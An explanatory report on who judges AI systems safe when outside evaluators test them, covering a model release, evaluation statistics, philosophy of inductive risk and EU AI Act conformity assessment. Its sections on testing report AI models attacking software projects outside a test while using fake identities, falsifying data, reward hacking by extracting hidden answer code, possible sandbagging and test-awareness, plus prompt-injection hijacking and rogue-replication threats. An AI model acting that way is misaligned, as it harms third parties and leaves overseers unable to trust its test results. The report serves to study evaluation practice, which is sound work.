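# Who decides that an AI system is safe when outside evaluators supply the evidence

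## Outside testing of AI systems and the decision to release them

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and faults before release. Since 2023 the leading developers have also let outside organisations, known as external evaluators, do part of the testing. These evaluators supply evidence about a model, but someone else usually decides whether it is safe enough to release to the public. That division raises the question this report addresses: if the model later does harm, who was responsible for judging it safe?

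### One release from start to finish

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company first tested the model itself. OpenAI's written policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for abilities that could lead to severe harm and requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the top threshold, "Critical", if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

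OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and asked it to find a way to break into it. They supervised but could not offer ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had a working attack after 29 hours, though on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Twelve hours later it had one for the official release. In a separate trial, it broke through the defences of a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours.

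Five outside organisations also tested versions of Astra. Irregular, a security company, set it 226 problems in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's evidence alone therefore made a weaker case for "Critical" than OpenAI's own evidence did, and OpenAI had to weigh the two. Gray Swan, another company, tried to hijack the model with instructions hidden in the material it was working on. It estimated that 8.5% of such attacks would succeed within 15 attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a virology test run by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, Astra got the highest score SecureBio had yet recorded. On a second test of knowledge about human pathogens, it did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol.

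The other two looked at how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked open-source software projects, in some cases creating fake identities to win their developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had three days to test Astra. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in up to half of the samples, Astra's reasoning included a remark that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial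 evidence for or against its alignment.

OpenAI staff wrote a Safeguards Report on the model's protections, including details the company withholds because attackers could use them. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, drew on the report to make a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. As OpenAI describes the process, no outside organisation takes part in this last step.

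OpenAI published two documents on launch day. *Safety overview* (2026) is a short, seven-point text that mentions external testing once, for jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions), and names no testers. The outside findings, including the attacks on simulated software projects, are in the much longer system card. OpenAI had said in an update before the launch that the system card would give details of its testing "at launch", so most readers first saw the evidence after the decision. A day later, The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations already had access and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. OpenAI later edited the card, adding a warning on 9 September that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and correcting some health scores on 22 September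 after finding a misconfigured test.

### Evaluation, assessment, determination, release

That release involved four kinds of act. An *evaluation* is a test or measurement of a model, such as Irregular's 226 problems. An *assessment* is a broader judgment on whether evidence supports a claim, such as the claim that Astra has reached the Critical threshold. A *safety determination* is the judgment that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable for a given use. The *release decision* is the decision to make the model available. It should rest on a safety determination, but the people making it will also consider customers, competitors and costs. OpenAI's wording, that the safeguards are "sufficient for Astra's public launch", does not separate the safety determination from the release decision.

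Outside evaluators may need more than their own test results to assess a model, and much of that evidence may come from the developer. In June 2026 METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated often, in one task by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and it considered neither number robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the general trend in AI capabilities.

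An external evaluator can also assess a developer's argument instead of its model. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. This criticism was serious, but it concerned the reasoning, and the risk may still have been low. METR's role also gave it no power to make Anthropic change course.

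The developer usually decides whether an AI system is safe. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model was far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and added that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR, which did some of the testing in this area, wrote in its own summary that it set out to collect evidence about the model's research abilities, not to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies (METR, 2026).

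There are good reasons for the work to fall to different parties. Testing takes specialist skill, and an outsider may notice what the people who built the model have stopped seeing. But calling a risk acceptable means saying how much danger other people should bear, and for what benefit, which no test score can settle. An evaluator with three days' access may also know too little about the safeguards, or about who will use the model, to give an answer. As for release, it lies with whoever controls the model unless the law gives somebody else a say. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes current practice in much these terms. Internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then the safeguards, the developer evaluates whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and outside work complements this process without replacing it. (The Forum calls all such outside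 work "third-party assessment", including plain testing, so the vocabulary in the field is looser than the one given here.)

A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes alongside a model, covering its tests, safeguards and known weaknesses. The developer publishes it even when someone else produced the findings. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives two benefits of publishing such reports: the results offer the public some evidence for safety claims, and other researchers can check the methods. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A system card can be hundreds of pages long without including one. A safety case might claim that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon, and would then set out the evidence, the assumptions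 and the conditions under which the claim holds. A reviewer can check each step of the argument for the flaws that the Frontier Model Forum lists, such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

### Who the outsiders are, and what they can do

METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research are research organisations particularly interested in severe risks. They can test whatever the developer gives them access to, publish what their agreement allows, and refuse the work if they dislike the terms, but they cannot delay a release. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Evaluators do not need an invitation to test a public model, and METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement.

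Commercial testing firms such as Irregular and Gray Swan have the powers their contracts give them. They can report a dangerous result to the developer, and the developer decides what to do about it.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, test models before release, by agreement with the developers. They can draw on government expertise that private testers lack, including on classified matters, and can warn ministers or officials directly. Neither licenses models, and any power to restrict a model belongs to other parts of government.

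Unlike the other outside evaluators, notified bodies can refuse a certificate that certain high-risk AI systems need under the EU's AI Act before they can lawfully go on the market. Notified bodies are organisations, often long-established product-testing companies, that an EU member state designates to check products against European law. The company responsible for the product (the Act's "provider") still declares on its own responsibility that the system complies. General-purpose models like Astra do not go through this procedure.

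Developers also want different things from outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirming the developer's own work, running new tests with the outsider's own methods, and adding expertise or capacity. METR's review of the Anthropic risk report tried to confirm the developer's work. The UK institute's simulated hacking exercises were new tests. OpenAI used the expertise of the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to build one of its biology question sets, but the evaluation remained OpenAI's. "Independently tested" could describe the first two cases fairly well, but hardly the third.

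### From 2023 to 2026

Outside evaluators have gained a better view of what AI developers know since 2023, but who decides whether to release a system has mostly not changed. Outside testing for dangerous abilities began on a small scale. METR, then called ARC Evals, reported on early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and the next entry in its public list of evaluations is GPT-4o, in August 2024. Between those dates, Britain and the United States set up government institutes, both of which have since changed their names. Evaluations then became more frequent, and METR lists fifteen reports up to September 2026, twelve of them in partnership with a developer. The subject matter also widened. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe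 by acting on their own, and Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of that argument. In 2026 METR ran two longer exercises on the risks inside AI companies, from February to March and from August to October. Its access still varied. METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026), published in November, gave observations from September based on remote access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It referred readers to a newer assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which drew on much more internal information. The closest arrangement is the embedded assessor, an evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with access to its internal models and records.

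## From a test result to a safety determination

An evaluator with staff inside a developer's offices can gather better evidence than one with three days of remote access, but no evaluator can conclude from a test score alone that a system is safe enough. That conclusion also requires facts from outside the test, such as how many people will use the system, and judgments about how much harm those people should have to put up with.

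### The steps in between

In an invented example, a company has built an AI assistant that manages customers' accounts. An outside evaluator tries 300 times to trick it into giving one customer's details to another, and every attempt fails. The table shows the steps from that result to a release.

| Step | In the example | What it adds | Who can supply that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | No disclosures in 300 attempts | The test worked properly and the scoring was right | The evaluator |
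| Claim about the model | The assistant discloses details in fewer than about 1% of attempts | The 300 attempts were like the ones it will meet in use, and the company will release the same version | The evaluator, with information from the developer |
| Estimate of risk in use | Up to about 100 disclosures a month | How many attempts there will be, who will make them, and how much harm each disclosure does | The developer for usage; specialists and governments for threats and harm |
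| Comparison with a limit | 100 is above or below the maximum | A maximum, and a rule for how sure to be of staying under it | Whoever writes the company policy, standard or law |
| Acceptance of the remaining risk | The company may expose its customers to this | The benefits justify the harm, and no reasonable change would reduce it | Someone with authority to answer for the people exposed; at present usually the developer |
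| Release | The assistant goes live | Customers, competitors, costs and legal duties | The developer, unless the law gives somebody else a say |

Evaluators are well placed to supply the measurement and the claim about the model, though they can easily get the claim wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), gives the example of a test of pathogen knowledge. A high score might mean the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or only that it knows a lot of microbiology.

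Estimating the risk of an AI system in use requires a *risk model*, an account of how an ability in the system could lead to harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds its own risk models. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, explains that the institute needs detailed risk modelling to turn evaluation results into assessments of risk. This work often requires highly sensitive information about possible attackers, which is a good reason for governments to do some of it. AISI also thought the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

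The limit may be on a model's ability or on its risk. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns ability, and OpenAI can still release a model that crosses it, as it did with Astra. A limit on risk would cap the harm expected with the safeguards working, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models asks developers to define criteria for accepting such risks. Staying under a limit does not settle whether the risk is acceptable either, because the limit may have been set for a different use, or the developer may be able to halve the risk with another month's work.

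### Three hundred attempts without a failure

Suppose the assistant discloses details with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. The chance of no disclosures in 300 attempts is then (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.99%. So if the evaluator sees no disclosures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, because a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Statisticians approximate this bound with the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of trials when none has failed.

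At 10,000 attempts a month, a rate of 1% means about 100 disclosures. The true figure could be much lower, even zero. A system with a rate of 0.1%, which would disclose details about 10 times a month, has a 74% chance of passing the same test, so a clean result barely distinguishes it from a system that never discloses anything. To bring the bound down to one disclosure a month, the evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

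The arithmetic also assumes that real attempts resemble the ones in the test, but attackers retry. If each attempt works 1% of the time, someone who makes 15 attempts has a 14% chance of getting through. And if someone finds a trick that works every time and posts it online, the 1% estimate no longer applies.

Even if the bound is right, whether 100 disclosures a month is tolerable depends on what is disclosed. The company might apologise for disclosing delivery dates and carry on, but 100 disclosures of medical records a month would be a scandal, and a single one might be too many. The 300 trials could be identical in both cases. To decide what is tolerable, somebody has to know how much harm each disclosure does, who suffers it, what the assistant does for those people and whether they agreed to the risk, and another 300 trials would not provide any of that information.

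The choice of 95% is also a judgment. Most scientists use it by convention, but that convention wasn't chosen with medical records in mind. At 99% confidence, the same clean result gives an upper bound of about 1.5%, or 150 disclosures a month.

### When the score itself moves

In the example, nobody doubts that the assistant withheld the details 300 times. With the strongest models, evaluators can't always trust the measurement.

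METR, for example, estimates a model's time horizon by running it six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a skilled person would need. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from early 2026, the first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

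The treatment of cheating mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose two estimates were about 11 hours and more than 270 hours. METR also tried excluding the cheating runs, which removed the data for several long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reported. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which is reasonable because a model that has found the answer key has not shown that it can do the task. But someone worried about a model escaping its developer's control might care a great deal that it looks for answer keys.

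The choice of a 50% success rate is also open to argument. A firm that wanted a model to do its bookkeeping would ask for something closer to 99%, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR can't measure that accurately without many more tasks. A criminal who can keep trying might accept 10%. METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are above 16 hours.

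Test results also depend on how many tokens, the small units of text that models process, evaluators pay for. When AISI raised the budget in a set of simulated network attacks from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget AISI tried. The result was therefore a lower bound, and an attacker who paid for more tokens could expect to do better. The *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work, can also improve performance. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available.

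OpenAI collected several of these cases in its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators. OpenAI asks evaluators to state which of three kinds of claim a test supports: that a model can do something when testers try hard to draw the ability out, that its safeguards hold against a given attack, or that it does better or worse than another model under the same conditions. Evidence for one kind of claim may be poor evidence for another. For example, a fixed harness allows a fair comparison between models, but it can make a strong model look weak if it lacks a tool the model needs. OpenAI also asks evaluators to report how they checked for reward hacking, refusals, broken tasks, answers the model had seen before, and *sandbagging*, in which a model does badly on purpose.

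Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to believe that high scores might block its deployment or lead to the removal of some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none of the similar samples without the threat. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't, so the correct answers are weaker evidence against sandbagging than they appear to be.

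The playbook is useful for getting from a test result to a claim about the model, but it doesn't settle how outsiders should test a model's tendencies, as opposed to its abilities. It also has no rule for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Evaluators sometimes draw conclusions about risk from their results. In November 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (range 75 to 350 minutes). It concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones with respect to two threats: automating AI research, and "rogue replication", in which a model spreads copies of itself outside anyone's control. The time horizon alone could not support that conclusion. METR also relied on OpenAI having made no risk-relevant changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could do in the world, and it would have needed OpenAI's word for much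 of that.

### The UK institute's test of Astra

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges but did not plant one in Zero Energy, and security experts reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

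GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the quickest run.

Successes like these are easier to draw conclusions from than 300 clean trials. One success shows that a model *can* do something, but a model that fails every trial may still be capable of it. AISI accordingly noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts also put the 95% lower bound on its success rate at about 78%, on this network and under these conditions.

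The conditions were unusual. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to navigate. A setup mistake by AISI also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) has the fullest account of these limits and adds that AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

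OpenAI had already rated both models Critical for cybersecurity. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, a model can earn that rating by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or by carrying out a complete attack on a hardened target from only a high-level instruction. AISI concluded that its results supported the rating, and in particular that the models could devise and carry out a new, complete attack. That conclusion is open to some argument, because an attack that begins from a foothold is not quite complete, and a network that nobody is monitoring is easier to attack than the best-defended real ones. But the setup error helped only with the start of the attack, and AISI had built the rest of the network to be hard. OpenAI's own tests on a browser and an operating system also support the rating, since they bear on the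 criterion about unknown flaws.

OpenAI had also chosen a cautious standard of proof. In August, before it released Astra, it concluded only that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", SiliconANGLE reported. Weak evidence of danger is enough to support that conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest category of Irregular's tests. That result does not contradict OpenAI's conclusion, but it would have seriously undermined a claim to have established the Critical ability beyond doubt.

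All of this concerns the model's abilities. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and, as Constantin reported, finished on 13 November, four days before OpenAI published the system card. OpenAI said it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted wider access. A safety determination depended mainly on whether those measures were good enough, which AISI could not judge from this test because the safeguards were switched off. So neither the test results nor AISI's agreement with the Critical rating can show whether the launch was safe or reckless.

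### Whether an evaluator can leave values out

One response is that evaluators should stick to measurement and leave value judgments to whoever makes the decision. Philosophers of science have argued for more than seventy years about whether that is possible.

The American philosopher Richard Rudner thought not. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Rudner argued as follows:

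1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Anyone would want much better evidence about the drug. Philosophers now call this the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting something false or rejecting something true.

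Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, rejected the first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do about it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor giving it to children needs to be surer that it is clean than a vet giving it to animals. The scientist who tests the batch may not know which of them will use it, so there is no single degree of evidence at which the scientist should accept that it is clean.

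This suits AI rather well, because the same model may end up drafting emails and advising hospitals. The evaluator of the account assistant could follow Jeffrey by reporting how probable each failure rate is, without ever calling the assistant secure. If the evaluator starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after 300 clean attempts it should be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, but only 26% sure that it is below 0.1%. It should expect about 33 disclosures a month. A parcel company and a hospital could reach different decisions from the same numbers. An evaluator that started with more confidence in the assistant would estimate lower failure rates, so its report would also have to state its starting assumption.

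Rudner anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 95%, Rudner wrote, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that being fairly sure of something is not the same as accepting a further claim about how sure one is. That seems right about a scientist's private opinions, but it helps less with a published report, which has to contain a definite number.

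Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Over about a dozen years, three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and calling one cancerous risks a false alarm, while calling it harmless risks missing a danger. So a scientist may have to weigh these errors against each other before there is any data from which to calculate a probability, and reporting probabilities at the end does not undo that. In a later book, Douglas added that values may properly affect how much evidence a scientist asks for but must not take the place of evidence. For example, a pathologist must not find no cancer because a client would prefer that result.

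The argument applies when an evaluator of AI systems decides which threats to test for, how much effort to spend, and where to set the cut-offs.

Choosing which threats to test for is a value judgment on any account. AISI concentrates on the risks with the greatest potential for harm, and on areas such as national security where a government has special expertise. Jeffrey could accept this, since people choose what to study before they have a hypothesis to assign a probability to. Rudner's argument, as he stated it, does not cover this choice either. The choice still affects the safety determination, because a decision-maker with good reports on hacking and biology may forget that nobody examined other threats.

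An evaluator's choice of how much testing to do is harder to reconcile with Jeffrey's view. *Early lessons* describes three levels of testing that AISI was piloting. Automated tests take a few days. If they turn up something worrying, AISI moves on to one or two weeks of partly manual work, and a large jump in ability can lead to several weeks of attacks by experts and studies of how much the model helps real people. This is very close to Rudner's view, because AISI wants more evidence when a mistake would be worse. An evaluator could report a probability after each level, as Jeffrey would wish. But if it stops after a few days because nothing turned up, it has in effect decided that missing something would not do too much harm. Token budgets raise the same difficulty, because nobody can say whether 10 million or 100 million tokens is right without a view about which attackers are worth worrying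 about.

Jeffrey's advice works better for cut-offs. METR gave several estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers who disagree with its usual rule on cheating can use a different estimate. But somebody first had to decide which runs counted as cheating. METR flags suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and then several people review them, much as the pathologists reviewed their slides. Throwing out a borderline success makes it more likely that a dangerous model will look weak, while keeping it makes it more likely that a weak model will look dangerous. Which of these mistakes reviewers fear more could affect the result if many runs are borderline, but it hardly matters if careful reviewers nearly always agree.

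The German philosopher Gregor Betz defended Jeffrey's position in 2013, arguing that scientists can avoid value judgments by hedging until what they say is beyond reasonable doubt. For GPT-5.4, an evaluator could hedge by reporting both 6 and 13 hours and explaining the difference. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator would have to report a range from 11 hours to more than 270. That would be honest, but no use to someone who had to decide the following week whether to release the model. METR used other test scores and the general trend to reach a conclusion, which required deciding how much of that evidence was enough.

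### A precedent in chemical regulation

American regulators faced the same problem with chemicals in the 1970s. Agencies had to set limits on suspected carcinogens based on little evidence, and critics accused them of distorting the science to fit their policies. Some wanted to move the scientific work to a separate body. Congress arranged for the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to study the proposal.

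The council's report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually known as the Red Book, distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment had four parts: finding out whether a substance can cause harm, working out how the harm increases with the dose, estimating people's exposure to the substance, and combining these into a description of the risk. Risk management meant deciding what to do, taking costs, politics and public attitudes into account. For AI, risk assessment runs from the measurement to the estimate of risk in use, and risk management begins with choosing a limit. The comparison is imperfect because AI systems, unlike chemicals, can face determined attackers looking for ways around their safeguards and can behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

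The Red Book advised against putting scientists and officials in separate organisations, though people often remember it as having called for this. It recommended that agencies keep the two activities distinct in their thinking and in their documents. It also acknowledged that risk assessment involves policy, and listed dozens of points at which the science gave no clear answer and an assessor had to pick an assumption, such as whether a chemical that causes tumours in rats at high doses also does so in people at low ones. It recommended that agencies write guidelines for these choices in advance, so that assessors would not make them afresh in each case, perhaps to suit the result they wanted.

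Later reviews by the council kept the distinction but loosened it. *Understanding Risk* (1996) criticized a process in which experts describe a risk and then hand over the description. It argued that the people who will live with a decision should help frame the questions from the start, because an excellent analysis of the wrong question is of little use to them. *Science and Decisions* (2009) recommended that officials and assessors agree at the outset on the decision to be made and the options, so that assessors could focus on work that might change the outcome. It also called for safeguards against officials pressuring assessors to produce the answer the officials preferred.

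Much of the separation still holds for AI, but mainly as a division of responsibility. An evaluator can do its job without deciding whether the public should bear a risk. AISI reported what the Astra models did on Zero Energy and which part of OpenAI's definition the results supported, and it did not need a view on whether OpenAI should sell the model. Running the test would not by itself have given such a view special weight, because skill at breaking into networks does not give anyone the authority to accept danger on other people's behalf.

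Value judgments enter an evaluation before the decision-maker sees the results, because somebody has to choose the threats, the budget, the scoring rule and how much certainty to require. If the developer makes those choices alone, it shapes part of the answer before the outside evaluators begin. In AISI's test of the safeguards on GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. AISI found an attack that worked on all of them, so OpenAI's choice of requests did no obvious harm. Had AISI found no such attack, the result would have been much harder to interpret.

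The chemical regulators' remedy of settling the awkward choices in advance would carry over fairly easily to AI evaluation. METR's rule on cheating already works like one of the Red Book's guidelines, and AISI has said it wants to define beforehand which results would put a model over a threshold. An evaluator could also publish the results under other reasonable rules and state how far readers can rely on them. Some proposals would express this reliability as a graded assurance level. These steps would not remove the value judgments, but outsiders could see who had made them.

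The developer's side of the record is less detailed. The Red Book allowed one agency to both estimate a risk and decide whether to accept it, as long as its documents kept the two separate. AI developers bring in separate organisations to do some of the testing, but a word such as OpenAI's "sufficient" covers both the estimate and the decision. A reader who disagrees with the launch cannot tell from that word whether OpenAI thought the risk was small or thought it was considerable but worth accepting.

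## Provider, notified body and authority under the EU AI Act

For AI systems it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act requires a fuller record from companies than OpenAI's word "sufficient". The provider of such a system must check it against a list of legal requirements before selling it and keep a signed declaration of conformity for ten years. Some of these systems also need a certificate from a notified body.

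*Conformity assessment* is the process of showing whether a system meets those requirements, which cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Article 9 comes closest to requiring that a system be safe enough. It requires a risk-management process that leaves only risk that "is judged to be acceptable". The provider runs that process and so makes the judgment. A notified body, if there is one, then decides whether the provider has met the requirement.

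*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, postponed these duties for providers until December 2027 at the earliest. Nobody therefore knows yet how strictly notified bodies will use their powers under the Act.

### Which systems need an outside assessment

The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI in products that EU law already regulated, such as medical devices and lifts. Providers of these systems mostly follow the procedure for the product. The second is AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and justice and elections.

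Very few of the uses in Annex III need a notified body. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight areas use "internal control", meaning that they assess their own systems. A company will be able to sell software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or scores people for loans before any outsider has examined it. Under certain conditions, the provider can also conclude that such a system poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk, though it must document its reasons and register the system. Only biometrics can require a notified body. That area covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or read their emotions.

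Even a biometrics company can avoid an outside assessment by following *harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that anyone who follows it meets the requirements it covers. If a standard is missing, the Commission can adopt its own *common specifications* instead.

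| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider alone, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, where the provider has applied no standard or only part of one, or where no standard or specification exists | A notified body |
| Biometrics, where the Commission cited the standard with a restriction | A notified body, for the restricted part |
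| The other seven areas of Annex III | The provider alone |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product law requires |

Treating standards this way is sensible because a good standard tells a provider which tests to run and how to judge the results, which leaves less for an outsider to decide. But the provider decides whether it has applied the standard in full, and a provider that gets this wrong will skip the assessment that might have caught the mistake. An authority could still catch it later, because *Article 16*, as the non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes it, requires the provider to demonstrate that its system conforms whenever a national authority makes a reasoned request.

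The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other seven areas by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It must first consider how well internal control is preventing harm and whether the notified bodies have the capacity for the extra work.

### When the provider assesses itself

Internal control consists of three checks, set out in *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (reproduced on the legal website Springlex). The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, first verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) meets the Act's rules. It then examines its technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that the documentation matches how it designed the tool and how it will monitor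 the tool after sale.

This is similar to what OpenAI did with Astra, because in both cases the company gathers the evidence and decides what it amounts to. The recruitment company must meet requirements that legislators wrote, whereas OpenAI wrote its own Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI had five outside organisations test Astra, and Annex VI doesn't require any outside testing.

### When a notified body decides

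Suppose that in 2028 a company in Lyon wants to start selling software that compares faces on a stadium's cameras with photographs of banned supporters. This is remote biometric identification. Unlocking a phone with its owner's face is not, because that only confirms that people are who they claim to be. The company has developed its own way of testing the software instead of applying harmonised standards, so it must go to a notified body. It would also have to if it had applied only part of a standard, or if no standard or common specification existed.

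The company may choose any notified body whose designation covers this kind of system. But if the system is meant for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, the company must use a market surveillance authority, the public agency that polices products on sale, as its notified body. The same software could therefore be judged by a private firm or by the state, depending on the customer.

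Under the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*, the company first applies for approval of its quality management system and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. It also applies for an assessment of the software's technical documentation. The notified body reads the documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the company's training and testing data. It may ask for more evidence or more tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy the notified body, the body must carry out adequate tests itself.

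Perhaps the company tested its software on volunteers in a well-lit office. The notified body asks for tests at night, in rain and in a crowd. The new results don't convince it, so it runs its own tests and finds that the software wrongly matches one in a thousand innocent faces. At a game with 30,000 spectators, stewards would get about 30 false alarms.

The notified body then has to decide whether 30 false alarms a game are tolerable for this use. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. A harmonised standard might have supplied one, or at least a method for choosing one. Without a standard, the company can propose a figure and defend it, but the notified body decides whether to accept it. Jeffrey wanted scientists to leave this sort of value judgment to other people, but here the law assigns it to the organisation that checks the evidence.

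If the software meets the requirements, the notified body must issue a certificate. If not, the notified body must refuse one and give detailed reasons. A refusal keeps the software off the market. A failure over the training data is likely to be especially expensive, because the company has to retrain the system before it can apply again.

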